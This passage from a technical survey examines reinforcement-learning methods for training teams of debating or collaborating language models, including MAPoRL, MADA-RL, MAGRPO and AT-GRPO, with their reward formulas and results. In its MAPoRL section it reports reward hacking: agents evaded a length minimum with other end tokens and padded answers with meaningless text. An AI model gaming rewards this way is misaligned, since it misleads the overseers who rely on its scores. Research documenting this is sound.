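Multiagent finetuning throws away the responses that lost the vote. Samanta and colleagues instead used them as examples of what to avoid. Their method, MACA, has three copies debate for two rounds and then trains them in one of several ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a pair of responses and raises the probability of the majority response relative to the minority one. KTO uses the same labels but doesn't need pairs. The table shows accuracy in debate on MATH, averaged over three seeds for the trained models:

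| Training | Qwen 2B | Llama 3B | Phi 4B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 37.8 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
| Imitation of majority responses | 37.1 | 35.3 | 45.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, rewarding agreement | 39.0 | 48.3 | 49.9 | 45.9 |
| KTO | 46.5 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 53.9 |
| DPO | 42.6 | 51.9 | 46.7 | 59.7 |

Imitation added little and sometimes made results worse, as in the MAPoRL experiments. Samanta and colleagues did not fully test multiagent finetuning, since they trained small adapters and did not divide the copies into generators and critics. Some of the gains from the other methods came from learning to finish within a limit of 256 tokens, although improvements remained without the limit.

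Training against minority responses makes a wrong vote more harmful, because DPO can then make correct responses less likely. In a sample of 2,226 responses, 68% of majority responses were correct, but so were 28% of minority responses. Even so, labels from the vote worked about as well as labels from the correct answers. On MATH, Llama 8B trained with DPO reached 60.8% using the vote and 61.8% using the correct answers.

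*Debate, Train, Evolve* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) used the debate's consensus as a GRPO reward to train a single model that then works alone. Six models gained 8.9 points on average on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of GSM8K, but one lost 2.4 points on GSM8K. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round, similar to the plateau in single-agent finetuning.

An earlier method, ACC-Collab, rewards help much more directly. Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *ACC-Collab*, trained an actor, which answers the question, and a critic, which comments on the answer. They valued each response z from either agent by the chance that the actor would finish with the correct answer y:

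$$r(z,x,y)=P(\text{final answer}=y\mid x,z).$$

To estimate this chance, they simulated another round of discussion several times, so a critic's comment was valued only for its effect on what the actor wrote next. They also prompted the agents towards the correct answer or a wrong one, and kept pairs of responses whose estimated values differed enough. They then used DPO to train first the critic with the actor fixed, then the actor with the critic fixed.

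On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3 8B scored 81.1% in untrained debate and 88.7% as a trained pair. When Estornell and colleagues paired a trained model with an untrained one, the pair scored 86.7% if the actor was trained and 83.4% if the critic was, so the actor accounted for more of the gain. The critic had trained with the untrained actor, so its score doesn't show whether it could help an unfamiliar partner. Untrained critics tended to agree with the actor's mistakes, while trained critics objected more often and in more detail. With the same method, Gemma-2 2B fell from 58% to 51% on MMLU.

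### MADA-RL: critics measured against the generators

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the generators and critics of multiagent finetuning but trains them by reinforcement learning with correct answers. The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and trained three generators and three critics, each with its own adapter. The three agents in each role trained on separate sets of 7,500 mathematics problems.

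The generators train alone with GRPO. A correct answer earns 2 points, and a smaller term, between −0.5 and 0.5, favours short answers. The trained generators then answer the problems, and the critics learn to write a better answer after reading theirs. If acc_G is the share of generators that got the problem right, the critic's advantage is

$$A_C=2\,(R_{\text{acc}}-\text{acc}_G)+R_{\text{len}},$$

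where R_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and R_len is the length term. Leaving length aside, the possible values are:

| Correct generators | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00 | −2.00 |

Pulici and colleagues call this a counterfactual advantage and describe it as training critics to correct the generators instead of repeating a correct answer. The table suggests a more modest effect, because being right earns the critic 2 points more than being wrong in every row. Like the pioneer's score in CORY, the generators' accuracy is already fixed when the critic starts to write, so it doesn't affect the average update, and the critic's only incentive is to be right. The formula can still change the noise in the updates, and it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation,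 which changes how much each problem counts.

The generators get no reward for giving the critics useful material. MADA-RL therefore has no team reward, even though its agents work as a team after training.

Across five mathematics benchmarks and ten seeds, the trained team averaged 41.9 ± 0.3%, compared with 39.9 ± 0.3% for untrained copies in the same debate. The generators alone scored 36.7%, barely above the original model's 36.1%, so most of the gain appeared in the critics' round. When the critics were trained with the ordinary GRPO advantage, the team scored 41.1%, and the 0.8-point difference from 41.9% was not statistically significant (p = 0.095).

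Pulici and colleagues also support their formula by noting that the critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, the highest rate of any model they tested. But the original model corrected it on 18.5% and another fine-tuned version on 19.3%, and neither had been trained as a critic. The trained team also generated about 34,000 tokens per question, and Pulici and colleagues have not compared it with a single strong model allowed the same number of tokens.

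They ran the comparison missing from multiagent finetuning, using one trained generator in all three generator places and one trained critic in all three critic places. This team scored 41.3%, 0.6 points below the team with six different adapters, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.5 to +0.3. Any benefit from giving the three agents in each role different weights was too small for the experiment to detect.

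## MAPoRL: rewarding an answer for its effect on later answers

MAPoRL can reward an agent for helping the agents that answer after it, because the reward for an answer may include the scores of later answers. MADA-RL, a later method, does not reward the agents that answer first for this help. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) call MAPoRL's approach "multi-agent post-co-training", in which models that have finished their ordinary training learn together how to discuss a question.

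### A discussion with a score for every answer

Each agent first answers the question alone. In every later turn, it reads the other agents' answers along with its own and writes a new one. The team's result is the majority vote among the last turn's answers. Most of the experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.4 billion parameters, on GSM8K and ANLI. ANLI is a set of deliberately difficult questions in which the model must decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

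The scores come from a verifier, a language model with an extra output layer that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. To train it for mathematics, Park and colleagues generated 100 solutions to each of 7,463 GSM8K questions and labelled each one correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They kept 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions per question. When the model had written too few of either kind, they prompted it for more, for example by asking for a solution with a trivial error. The verifier classified 91% of GSM8K solutions and 92% of ANLI solutions correctly. The agents then trained on separate questions, without an answer key, using the verifier's scores.

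From the second turn on, the agents' prompts also include the verifier's score for each agent's previous answer, with a note that a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. An agent could therefore improve by learning to follow the highest-scored answer, without getting better at judging its partners' reasoning.

A learned verifier can also lead to reward hacking. The agents began to write very short answers, so Park and colleagues penalised anything under 50 tokens. Some agents then got around the minimum by using other end tokens. On ANLI, agents padded their answers with meaningless text until the researchers added a check that the answer contained real reasoning. The researchers also penalised repeated phrases and stray text after the final answer.

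### What an answer earns

Let V with subscripts t and a be the verifier's score for agent a's answer in turn t. With A agents and T turns, the influence-aware reward for that answer is

$$R_{t,a}=\frac{1}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[V_{t,a}+\sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A}V_{t',j}\Big].$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later turns. The fraction at the front keeps the weights adding up to 1. The paper also defines two simpler rewards, an immediate one that counts only the current answer and a cumulative one that adds the same agent's later answers. For two agents, two turns and no discounting (γ = 1), a first-turn answer has these weights:

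| Reward | Its own score | The agent's next answer | The partner's next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Influence-aware | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A last-turn answer earns only its own score under all three. The two agents' influence-aware rewards are aligned but not identical, because their first answers earn the same amount from the second turn but each also earns half of its own score. In longer discussions and larger teams, a larger share of a first answer's reward depends on the partners' later answers. With three agents and three turns, that share is 4/9.

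Suppose the verifier is perfect, agent 1 starts with a wrong answer, agent 2 starts with a right one, and both finish with the right answer. Agent 1's first answer earns 1/2 and agent 2's earns 1. Their last answers earn 1 each, even if agent 1 merely copied agent 2's. Agent 1 can therefore free-ride, but doing so halves its first-turn reward.

As in CORY, a less accurate first answer can earn more if it is more useful. In the CORY example, the first style was right 50% of the time and led to a right next answer 60% of the time, while the second was right 45% of the time and led to a right next answer 75% of the time. If those rates of right next answers hold for both agents, the first style earns 0.55 under MAPoRL and the second earns 0.60. The final vote depends only on the second turn, where the second style is ahead by 15 percentage points, but its reward is only 0.05 higher because agents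 are also rewarded for their own first answers. This weakens the incentive to help.

Unlike the observer's reward in CORY, this formula contains no score that was fixed before the agent began to write. But it rewards the agent for the quality of later answers whether or not the agent affected them. If agent 2 would have solved the problem anyway, agent 1 still receives its quarter.

It's unclear how much of this applies to the reported results. Park and colleagues present the influence-aware reward as their main formula, but they also say that the experiments use other choices, and their list of settings for every experiment includes only the cumulative reward, with γ at 1. That reward doesn't count the partner's next answer, so in a two-turn discussion it gives an agent no incentive to help the partner. In longer discussions, an agent could gain from helping only if the partner's improvement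 later improved the agent's own answers.

### One adapter per agent and turn

Park and colleagues train the agents with multi-agent PPO, in which every agent updates its own policy from the same discussions. The value model predicts the reward from the discussion so far. The reward arrives at the last token of each answer, and a KL penalty applies at every token. They estimate the advantage with generalized advantage estimation, a standard method that combines the differences between the value model's predictions from one token to the next.

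In the paper's notation, each agent has separate weights and a separate value model for each turn. In practice, these are all LoRA adapters on one frozen, compressed base model, each with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the base. Park and colleagues describe the adapters agent by agent in the appendix and don't state outright that each turn has its own, but they report separate results for a "turn-2" model and a "turn-3" model, which fits the notation.

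In its main experiment, MAPoRL trained two agents over three turns but left the first turn untrained, because the aim was to improve collaboration instead of knowledge of the task. Taken literally, the notation then implies four trained policies and four value models. Pulici and colleagues criticise earlier debate training, including MAPoRL, for this kind of computational overhead and complexity. Leaving the first turn untrained also means that only second-turn answers could be rewarded for helping later answers, and the cumulative reward ruled out even that.

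The tests then used three agents, one more than in training. At least two of them probably used the same trained adapter, which would make them exact copies of each other.

### A game in which collaboration has to pay

Park and colleagues use a small game to argue for training the agents together. Two agents choose in each turn whether to collaborate or to act independently. Acting independently earns R_ind. Collaborating earns less at first, R_col, but once the agents have collaborated at the same time often enough, each earns a higher reward, R_syn, which the paper sets to 1. The two formal observations concern the simplest version, with two turns and a single joint collaboration needed. The total over both turns depends on the first choice:

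| First-turn choices | Agent 1 earns | Agent 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both collaborate | R_col + 1 | R_col + 1 |
| Only agent 1 collaborates | R_col + R_ind | 2R_ind |
| Both act independently | 2R_ind | 2R_ind |

Observation 1 concerns an agent that learns beside a partner with fixed behaviour. If the partner collaborates with probability π, the agent should collaborate when

$$(1-R_{\text{ind}})\,\pi\;\ge\;R_{\text{ind}}-R_{\text{col}}.$$

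The left side is the expected gain from reaching the higher reward, and the right side is the reward lost by trying. With R_ind at 0.5 and R_col at 0.3, the partner must collaborate at least 40% of the time. If the partner collaborates only 30% of the time, collaborating earns 0.95 on average and acting independently earns 1.

In Observation 2, both agents learn, and each receives a small bonus for keeping its choices random. As this bonus shrinks towards zero, the agents settle on collaboration under a condition that the statement and the proof give differently. The statement appears to exchange R_col and R_ind in one term. The proof's version comes down to

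$$1>3R_{\text{ind}}-2R_{\text{col}},$$

which the example satisfies, since the right side is 0.9.

This condition holds exactly when the threshold in Observation 1 is below 50%. Joint learning therefore favours collaboration on the same questions as learning beside a partner that collaborates half the time. Park and colleagues also simulated the game with R_ind drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and R_col between 0 and R_ind. With these draws, joint learning in the two-turn game would favour collaboration on 55% of questions. A single learner would collaborate on 44% if its fixed partner did so 30% of the time, and on 62% if the partner did so 70% of the time. (These percentages follow from the formulas and are not in the paper.) Joint learning therefore has an advantage only over learning beside a fixed partner that collaborates less than half the time, though it also has the benefit that both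 agents can change.

Observation 2 also assumes that the game with the randomness bonus has only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. In the example, this is true when the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the value in the paper's simulations. Both agents then collaborate about 94% of the time. At a weight of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium in which each collaborates about 2% of the time, and agents that rarely collaborate at first could stay there.

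A larger assumption is that collaboration has the structure of this game, in which collaborating lowers an agent's reward at first, one agent's effort achieves nothing unless the other makes the same effort, and success brings a larger reward. In a real discussion, a clear explanation can help a partner that offers nothing in return. The game shows why agents might fail to cooperate under these conditions, but Park and colleagues did not measure whether the conditions hold for language models.

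### Accuracy by turn

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three agents. The rows for agents trained and tested on the same task were calculated by adding the share of answers that stayed correct at each turn to the share that became correct. The agents trained on mathematics used questions from TinyGSM, a synthetic extension of GSM8K.

| Test | Agents | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
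| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Trained on mathematics | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | Trained on ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | Trained on ANLI | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| ANLI | Trained on mathematics | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Discussion between untrained agents barely helped in the second turn and did harm in the third. Training changed this, most clearly on GSM8K. At turn 2, untrained agents corrected a wrong answer in 10.2% of cases and abandoned a right one in 9.1%. For trained agents, the figures were 14.3% and 2.3%. The difference between the two rates therefore grew by 10.9 points, with 6.8 points coming from keeping more right answers and 4.1 from correcting more wrong ones.

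To test whether the agents had simply become better at mathematics, Park and colleagues gave the trained models the questions without any discussion. On GSM8K, accuracy was 60.9% for the original Phi-3, 60.4% for the turn-2 model and 61.1% for the turn-3 model. On ANLI, the scores were 45.1%, 45.8% and 45.3%. This is good evidence that the training didn't teach the models more about the tasks.

It is harder to say what the training did teach the agents. They might have learned to reason about their partners' answers, to reconsider their own, or to follow the verifier's scores. Training an agent to revise alone, with the verifier's score but no partner, would help separate these explanations. The framework already covers this case, since a team of one agent is a model that corrects itself, but none of the five main experiments tests it.

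They also lack a simpler baseline, which would pick the answer with the highest verifier score from several independent ones. Three agents write nine answers over three turns, so a fair version would choose from nine. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) defines majority voting as the agents' result before any discussion. By that definition, the first-turn column is already a voting baseline, but it uses only three answers, while the full discussion uses nine.

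The abstract goes further and says the experiments show that training single models is not enough to encourage collaboration. The main experiments with language models compare trained teams with untrained teams and with teams that learned by imitation. They don't compare joint training with training one agent beside a frozen partner, although the game is about that difference. Better-controlled comparisons with single-agent training came only in 2026.

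### Transfer to another task

Agents trained on ANLI reached 72.0% on GSM8K at turn 3, against 64.0% for untrained agents. This gap overstates the transfer, because the untrained agents had scored 68.8% at turn 2 and a developer could have stopped them there. The advantage over that score is 3.2 points. For agents trained on GSM8K and tested on ANLI, the advantage over the best untrained turn is 2.1 points.

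Each test had about 1,200 or 1,300 questions, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points. The gains in both directions suggest that the agents learned some transferable skill, though training on the task itself helped much more. On GSM8K, agents trained on ANLI improved by 4.3 points from the first turn to the third, about a third of the 13.2-point improvement of agents trained on mathematics. The skill might include using the verifier's scores, which appear in the same format on both tasks.

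### Imitating good discussions

Park and colleagues also tried to teach collaboration by supervised fine-tuning. They had untrained agents produce 12,800 discussions of mathematics questions, discarded those with a wrong final vote, and kept the 1,280 whose final answers the verifier scored highest. A model trained to imitate these discussions was less accurate than the untrained model, by 11.1 points at turn 2 (57.8%) and 11.4 points at turn 3 (52.5%).

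This filter may have kept a lot of bad behaviour. A discussion can end with a correct vote even if one agent abandoned a right answer along the way. Imitation reinforces that turn as much as the others, while reinforcement learning gives it a low score. Multiagent finetuning, which selects each copy's responses separately and includes a set share of corrections, improved accuracy through imitation. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of choosing examples than against imitation in general. The imitation run also used only a tenth as many examples as the reinforcement learning run had questions.

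### Bonuses for changing one's mind and for changing others'

Park and colleagues also tried adding explicit bonuses to the verifier's score. The α bonuses depend on how an agent revises its own answer. An agent that moves from a wrong answer to a right one earns α₁ if most of the others were already right and α₀ if most were wrong. Moving from right to wrong brings a penalty of the same size. α₁ encourages an agent to accept good advice, and α₀ encourages it to resist bad advice.

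The β bonuses depend on how the other agents' answers change. If the majority moves from wrong to right after an agent's answer, the agent receives β₁ if its answer was right and β₀ if it was wrong, since a wrong answer may still have contained something useful. If the majority moves from right to wrong, the agent receives the corresponding penalty. These bonuses come closer than the main reward to rewarding influence, but an agent can receive them without having caused the change.

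Park and colleagues tested the bonuses in two-turn discussions. They measured the net improvement, the share of cases that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. Their Δ₁ covers the cases behind the bonuses with subscript 1, and Δ₀ the cases behind those with subscript 0. In both results tables the headings of the two columns appear to be swapped, because the printed values match the definitions only when exchanged. The following tables recompute them from the underlying shares, in percent of cases. The first covers an agent's own revisions:

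| Bonus | Majority right: corrected | Majority right: spoiled | Δ₁ | Majority wrong: corrected | Majority wrong: spoiled | Δ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.86 | 5.29 | 17.57 | 12.44 | 5.63 | 6.81 |
| α₁ = 2 | 21.94 | 2.70 | 19.24 | 12.59 | 5.21 | 7.38 |
| α₀ = 2 | 22.72 | 5.00 | 17.72 | 12.41 | 5.63 | 6.78 |

Park and colleagues report that α₁ improved Δ₁ by 9.5%, and the recomputed figures confirm it. They interpret this as agents following correct majorities more often, but the share of such corrections fell slightly. The gain came from agents abandoning fewer right answers. The reported 2.57% gain in Δ₀ from α₀ depends on a printed baseline of 6.61. The underlying shares give 6.81, and with that baseline the bonus makes no real difference.

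The second table covers changes in the majority's answer, grouped by whether the agent's own earlier answer was right:

| Bonus | Agent right: majority corrected | Agent right: majority spoiled | Δ₁ | Agent wrong: majority corrected | Agent wrong: majority spoiled | Δ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 0.70 | 1.51 | 2.26 | 4.53 | −2.27 |
| β₁ = 2 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 2.31 | 4.61 | −2.30 |
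| β₀ = 2 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 1.77 | 1.61 | 3.60 | −1.99 |

The figure of about 0.69% for the share of majorities spoiled after a right answer under β₁ is a guess. The paper prints 0.0686 (6.86%), but only a figure ten times smaller fits the net result it reports.

The reported 17.2% gain from β₀ is the rise in Δ₁ from 1.51 to 1.77. Park and colleagues treat it as evidence that rewarding wrong but useful answers improves collaboration, but Δ₁ covers cases where the agent was right. The relevant measure is Δ₀, which covers cases where the agent was wrong. It improved from −2.27 to −1.99. Corrections after a wrong answer fell from 2.26% to 1.61%, but changes from a right majority to a wrong one fell by more. A possible reason is that wrong answers harmed the majority about twice as often as they helped it, so the β₀ bonus worked mostly as a penalty for being wrong.

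All these effects are small. A change of 0.26 percentage points would be three or four questions on a test the size of GSM8K, and the tables give no margins of error. Park and colleagues describe the overall gain from the bonuses in three-turn discussions as relatively modest.

### Partners that are not copies

The reward does not require the partner to be a copy. An answer earns a share of the partner's next score whatever model the partner runs on, and each agent updates only its own weights. Park and colleagues trained Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and with Llama-3-8B. Loading two base models took so much memory that they limited these teams to two agents and two turns. They found that these pairs could do better than either model alone, especially when the models had different strengths. By contrast, *Learning from Self-Debate* considers only agents with identical architectures.

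The mixed pairs show that MAPoRL can train cooperation between different models, so its results don't depend on a model recognising or favouring its copies. But the two models in each pair trained together, so a model might learn habits that suit its partner and work badly with another.

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues argue in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) that this is common and that free-riding is one cause. In their model, each agent's payoff is a shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort. An agent that has learned to leave the work to a diligent partner fails when paired with a less diligent one. MAPoRL has a weak version of the same structure, since agents can share the benefit of a good answer while each incurs its own KL penalty.

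As a remedy, Qu and colleagues train each agent against a pessimistic version of its partner, which behaves worse than the real one but within plausible limits. A free-rider then does badly, because the worst thing its partner can do is stop working. In one example, two robots push an object towards a target, and each is penalised for its own effort. With ordinary objectives, each supplies a third of the force needed, for a total of two thirds. Moderate pessimism raises each robot's share to 40% and the total to 80%. In their experiments, agents trained independently with PPO consistently learned to free-ride, while the pessimistic agents worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners. Their tests with language models were preliminary and small.

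Park and colleagues also say that the slightly different rewards encourage agents to take on different roles. But the reward formula is the same for every agent, so it gives none of them a distinct role. Separate adapters allow the agents to become different, but the experiments measure accuracy and changes of answer for the team and don't compare one agent's behaviour with another's. The method builds in a division of labour only between turns, with separate weights for revising an answer in turn 2 and revising it again in turn 3.

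## MAGRPO, AT-GRPO and Dr. MAS: group-relative training on a joint outcome

GRPO, unlike MAPoRL, needs no value models. It compares answers to the same prompt, but agents in a team rarely share a prompt, because their roles differ and what an agent reads in a later turn depends on what its partners have written. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems* (2025), an early attempt to adapt GRPO, used a search team in which one agent rewrote the query, another selected results and a third wrote the answer. MAGRPO, AT-GRPO and Dr. MAS differ mainly in which outputs they compare.

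### MAGRPO: one advantage for the whole team

In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of one model, each with its own weights. For every task, the pair produces G team rollouts. A program scores the pair's combined output after each turn. If r is that score and H the number of turns, the return and the advantage of rollout g from turn t onwards are

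$$R_t^{(g)}=\sum_{\tau=t}^{H-1} r_\tau^{(g)},\qquad A_t^{(g)}=R_t^{(g)}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_t^{(j)}.$$

Both agents update on the same advantage. If four rollouts return 4, 3, 3 and 2, the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1, and everything both agents wrote in the best rollout becomes more likely. Unlike standard GRPO, MAGRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation or clip its updates. The KL penalty is zero in the main text, but the appendix lists a coefficient of 0.02 for the writing tasks.

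The whole reward is joint. Liu and colleagues defend this choice with a game in which two agents together earn 10 points if both choose option 1, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If a designer splits the 10 points equally but gives 6 of the 7 to the agent that chose option 2, each agent gains by switching from option 1 while its partner stays, and the team ends up with 7. If both agents receive the full team score, neither has a reason to switch. The argument applies only to badly designed individual rewards, since the paper also gives a split of the 7 points (4 and 3) under which neither agent gains by switching.

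### Writing and coding in pairs

In one writing task, two Qwen3-1.7B agents summarised a Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail. In the other, they expanded the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction, one covering the background and the other the methods. Neither agent saw the other's text. The reward depended on the ratios of the two texts' lengths and unique word counts, the overlap in their vocabulary, and the variety of transition words. For full marks on length, the detailed summary had to be 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the brief one.

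On the summaries, the trained pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 23.2% for the same pair untrained and 36.7% for a single Qwen3-4B. On the introductions, it earned 93.1%, compared with 87.7% for the best untrained arrangement, in which one agent read the other's text before writing. The agents learned to coordinate, because the right length for one text depends on the length of the other. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a summary is accurate, so these scores are weak evidence of the quality of the writing. Both the trained and untrained pairs were three times as fast as the single model, because their two small models worked in parallel.

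The coding task has a better measure of success. One Qwen2.5-Coder-3B agent writes a helper function, aux, and the other writes the main function without seeing the helper's code. The reward has four levels, and the pair must satisfy each before earning the next: both functions exist, the combined program has valid syntax, it passes some unit tests, and the main function calls the helper. The last level is worth more if the main function does more than pass its input to the helper. Liu and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, and CoopHumanEval, their own selection of problems that two programmers can sensibly divide. The table gives percentages.

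| Method | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval | Cooperation score, HumanEval | Cooperation score, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8 | 63.4 | – | – |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6 | 66.7 | – | – |
| Untrained pair, no communication | 42.5 | 40.1 | 22.7 | 24.0 |
| Untrained pair, main agent reads the helper | 56.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
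| MAGRPO, two turns | 68.4 | 75.0 | 84.9 | 86.3 |

According to the appendix, the two-turn version had help from Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, which read the code and the unit tests after the first turn and suggested corrections. The baselines had no such help, so the one-turn version is the fairer comparison. It did worse than the trained single model on HumanEval but better on the problems chosen because they can be split into parts. Training taught the pair to work together, since the untrained pair passed only about 40% of the tests under the same conditions.

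Liu and colleagues describe four patterns in the resulting programs. The main function may tidy up the helper's result, call the helper repeatedly in a loop, use it to choose between cases, or keep a complete backup solution in case the helper fails. In one example, where the task was to return x if n is prime and y otherwise, the helper tested whether n was prime and the main function used the result to choose. The main agent had to guess that the helper would do this. Two copies of one model may be unusually good at such guesses, but they didn't test a pair of different models.

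The backup pattern is a weaker kind of collaboration. A main function that calls the helper and also contains its own full solution earns the cooperation bonus even if the helper contributes nothing. In the paper's example, the function must return the larger of two values, or None if they are equal. Its backup runs only if the helper crashes. When the two numbers are equal, the helper returns one of them instead of crashing, so the main function returns the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues say the main agent usually did little more than provide backups and tidy up, which they attribute to the small amount of training data suited to cooperation.

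### AT-GRPO: comparing messages written at the same point

Comparing whole rollouts gets noisier as they grow longer. Suppose a programmer agent starts one rollout with a nearly correct program and another with a badly flawed one. In the next turn, a useless edit to the good program can earn a higher score than an excellent edit to the bad one. *MAS-OPD* (2026) gives the same reason for doubting that ordinary GRPO works for teams.

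*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups outputs by agent and turn. On its turn, each agent writes four candidate messages from the same prompt. The algorithm scores them, calculates GRPO advantages among those four, and continues the rollout with the best one. The next agent then writes four candidates. An episode lasts up to four turns.

The reward mixes a joint part with an individual part:

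$$r_{t,i}=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{team}}+r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}},$$

with α set to 1. In the coding team, one agent writes a program and the other writes tests for it. The team reward is the share of the benchmark's own tests that the program passes. The programmer's individual reward is mostly the same share again, plus small amounts for code that compiles and runs. The tester's individual reward depends mainly on whether a known correct solution passes its tests, which discourages wrong tests.

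The team reward may have less influence than the formula suggests. In the published pseudocode, the algorithm scores all four candidates before the next agent acts. The tester's four candidates are therefore paired with the same program, earn the same team reward, and differ only in their individual rewards. Because the team reward is the same for all four, it cancels out of their advantages. A test that exposes a bug and leads the programmer to fix it in the next turn earns the tester nothing extra. The actual software may work differently from the pseudocode.

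Zhao and colleagues justify continuing with the highest-scoring candidate by assuming that a higher immediate score never comes with a lower chance of final success. That assumption excludes cases like the one in CORY, where a less accurate answer is more useful to the partner.

### Planning results and their baselines

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. The planning tasks were 4×4 Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets in a small grid) and Plan-Path (finding a route through a grid with obstacles). The table shows the 8B model's percentage accuracy on these tasks, two programming benchmarks and two sets of competition mathematics problems.

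| Method | Sudoku | Sokoban | Plan-Path | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 48.0 | 9.0 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 55.0 |
| One agent, GRPO | 54.0 | 14.0 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 12.1 | 18.3 | 54.8 |
| Untrained team | 72.0 | 16.0 | 71.0 | 28.0 | 17.6 | 36.6 | 56.5 |
| Team, ordinary GRPO | 99.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 24.2 | 10.3 | 33.3 | 53.2 |
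| AT-GRPO, shared policy | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 30.3 | 18.1 | 50.0 | 56.8 |
| AT-GRPO, one policy per role | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 33.1 | 18.1 | 57.0 | 56.6 |

Zhao and colleagues summarise the planning results as a rise from 14–47% for a single trained agent to 96.0–99.5%. The lower range leaves out Sudoku, where the single agent scored 54%. The summary also covers only the 8B model. With the 1.7B model, AT-GRPO solved no more than 11.5% of the Sokoban puzzles.

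The larger problem is that the single agent had no code tool. In the team, one agent writes a Python program, the software runs it, and the other agent reads the result before choosing the moves. A short search program solves these puzzles easily, so the ability to run code may account for much of the gain. Ordinary GRPO also brought the team to 99% on Sudoku and 96% on Plan-Path. Grouping by agent and turn made a large difference in planning only on Sokoban, where the team reached 96% or more, compared with 30% under ordinary GRPO. This grouping also prevented the losses that ordinary GRPO caused in programming and mathematics.

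The same caution applies to a comparison with MAPoRL. On GSM8K with Phi-3-mini, MAPoRL reached 81.0% and AT-GRPO 88.7%, but an untrained team that could run code scored 84.4%.

The high accuracy on planning tasks doesn't depend on detailed rewards. In the main experiments, the planner's reward included hints, such as points for moves along a shortest path. When Zhao and colleagues instead rewarded only final success and correct output format, accuracy was 99.5% on Sudoku, 93% on Sokoban and 89% on Plan-Path, at most four percentage points lower than before.

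In the dialogues, Zhao and colleagues found that the agent with the tool had learned to write standard search algorithms, such as breadth-first search. The planner checked the program's output and corrected the list of moves. The 1.7B agents learned this only by training together. On Plan-Path, agents trained alone scored 11.0% and 14.5% individually and 16.0% when combined into a team, while agents trained together scored 96.0%.

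### One policy or two, and what happens after a swap

Separate policies helped most in programming. With the 1.7B model, they scored 24.0% on LiveCodeBench and 7.8% on CodeContests, compared with 20.9% and 4.8% for a shared policy. Zhao and colleagues report an average advantage of 3.05 points, but this covers only these two benchmarks. With APPS, their third programming benchmark, the average is 2.4 points.

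In mathematics, the shared 1.7B policy scored higher than separate policies on OlympiadBench (39.6% against 35.2%), and the two arrangements were almost equal with the 8B model. The seven-point gap on AIME 2024 in the table is a difference of two problems, because the test has only 30. Zhao and colleagues conclude that separate policies suit roles with distinct skills, while overlapping roles benefit from shared training data. These results fit that explanation but are too few to establish it. A later comparison of 36 training runs is a more careful test of whether to share a policy.

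The clearest evidence of specialization is that accuracy fell from 96.0% to 6.0% when Zhao and colleagues swapped the roles of two 1.7B policies trained separately for Plan-Path. An untrained team scored 10.0%, so each policy was no better at the other's role than the model it started from, and perhaps worse. Part of the drop may come from output format, since one role must produce a Python program and the other a list of moves. Good performance didn't require specialization, since a single shared policy playing both roles also reached 96.0%.

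### Dr. MAS: a separate baseline for each agent

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to comparing whole team rollouts, but accounts for agents that work mostly in rollouts that are going badly. Suppose a team attempts one question 20 times. Agent A is active in 16 of the attempts, and 15 of them succeed. Agent B is called only in the other four, when the problem looks difficult, and one of them succeeds. The overall success rate is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4.

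| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward when active | 0.94 | 0.25 |
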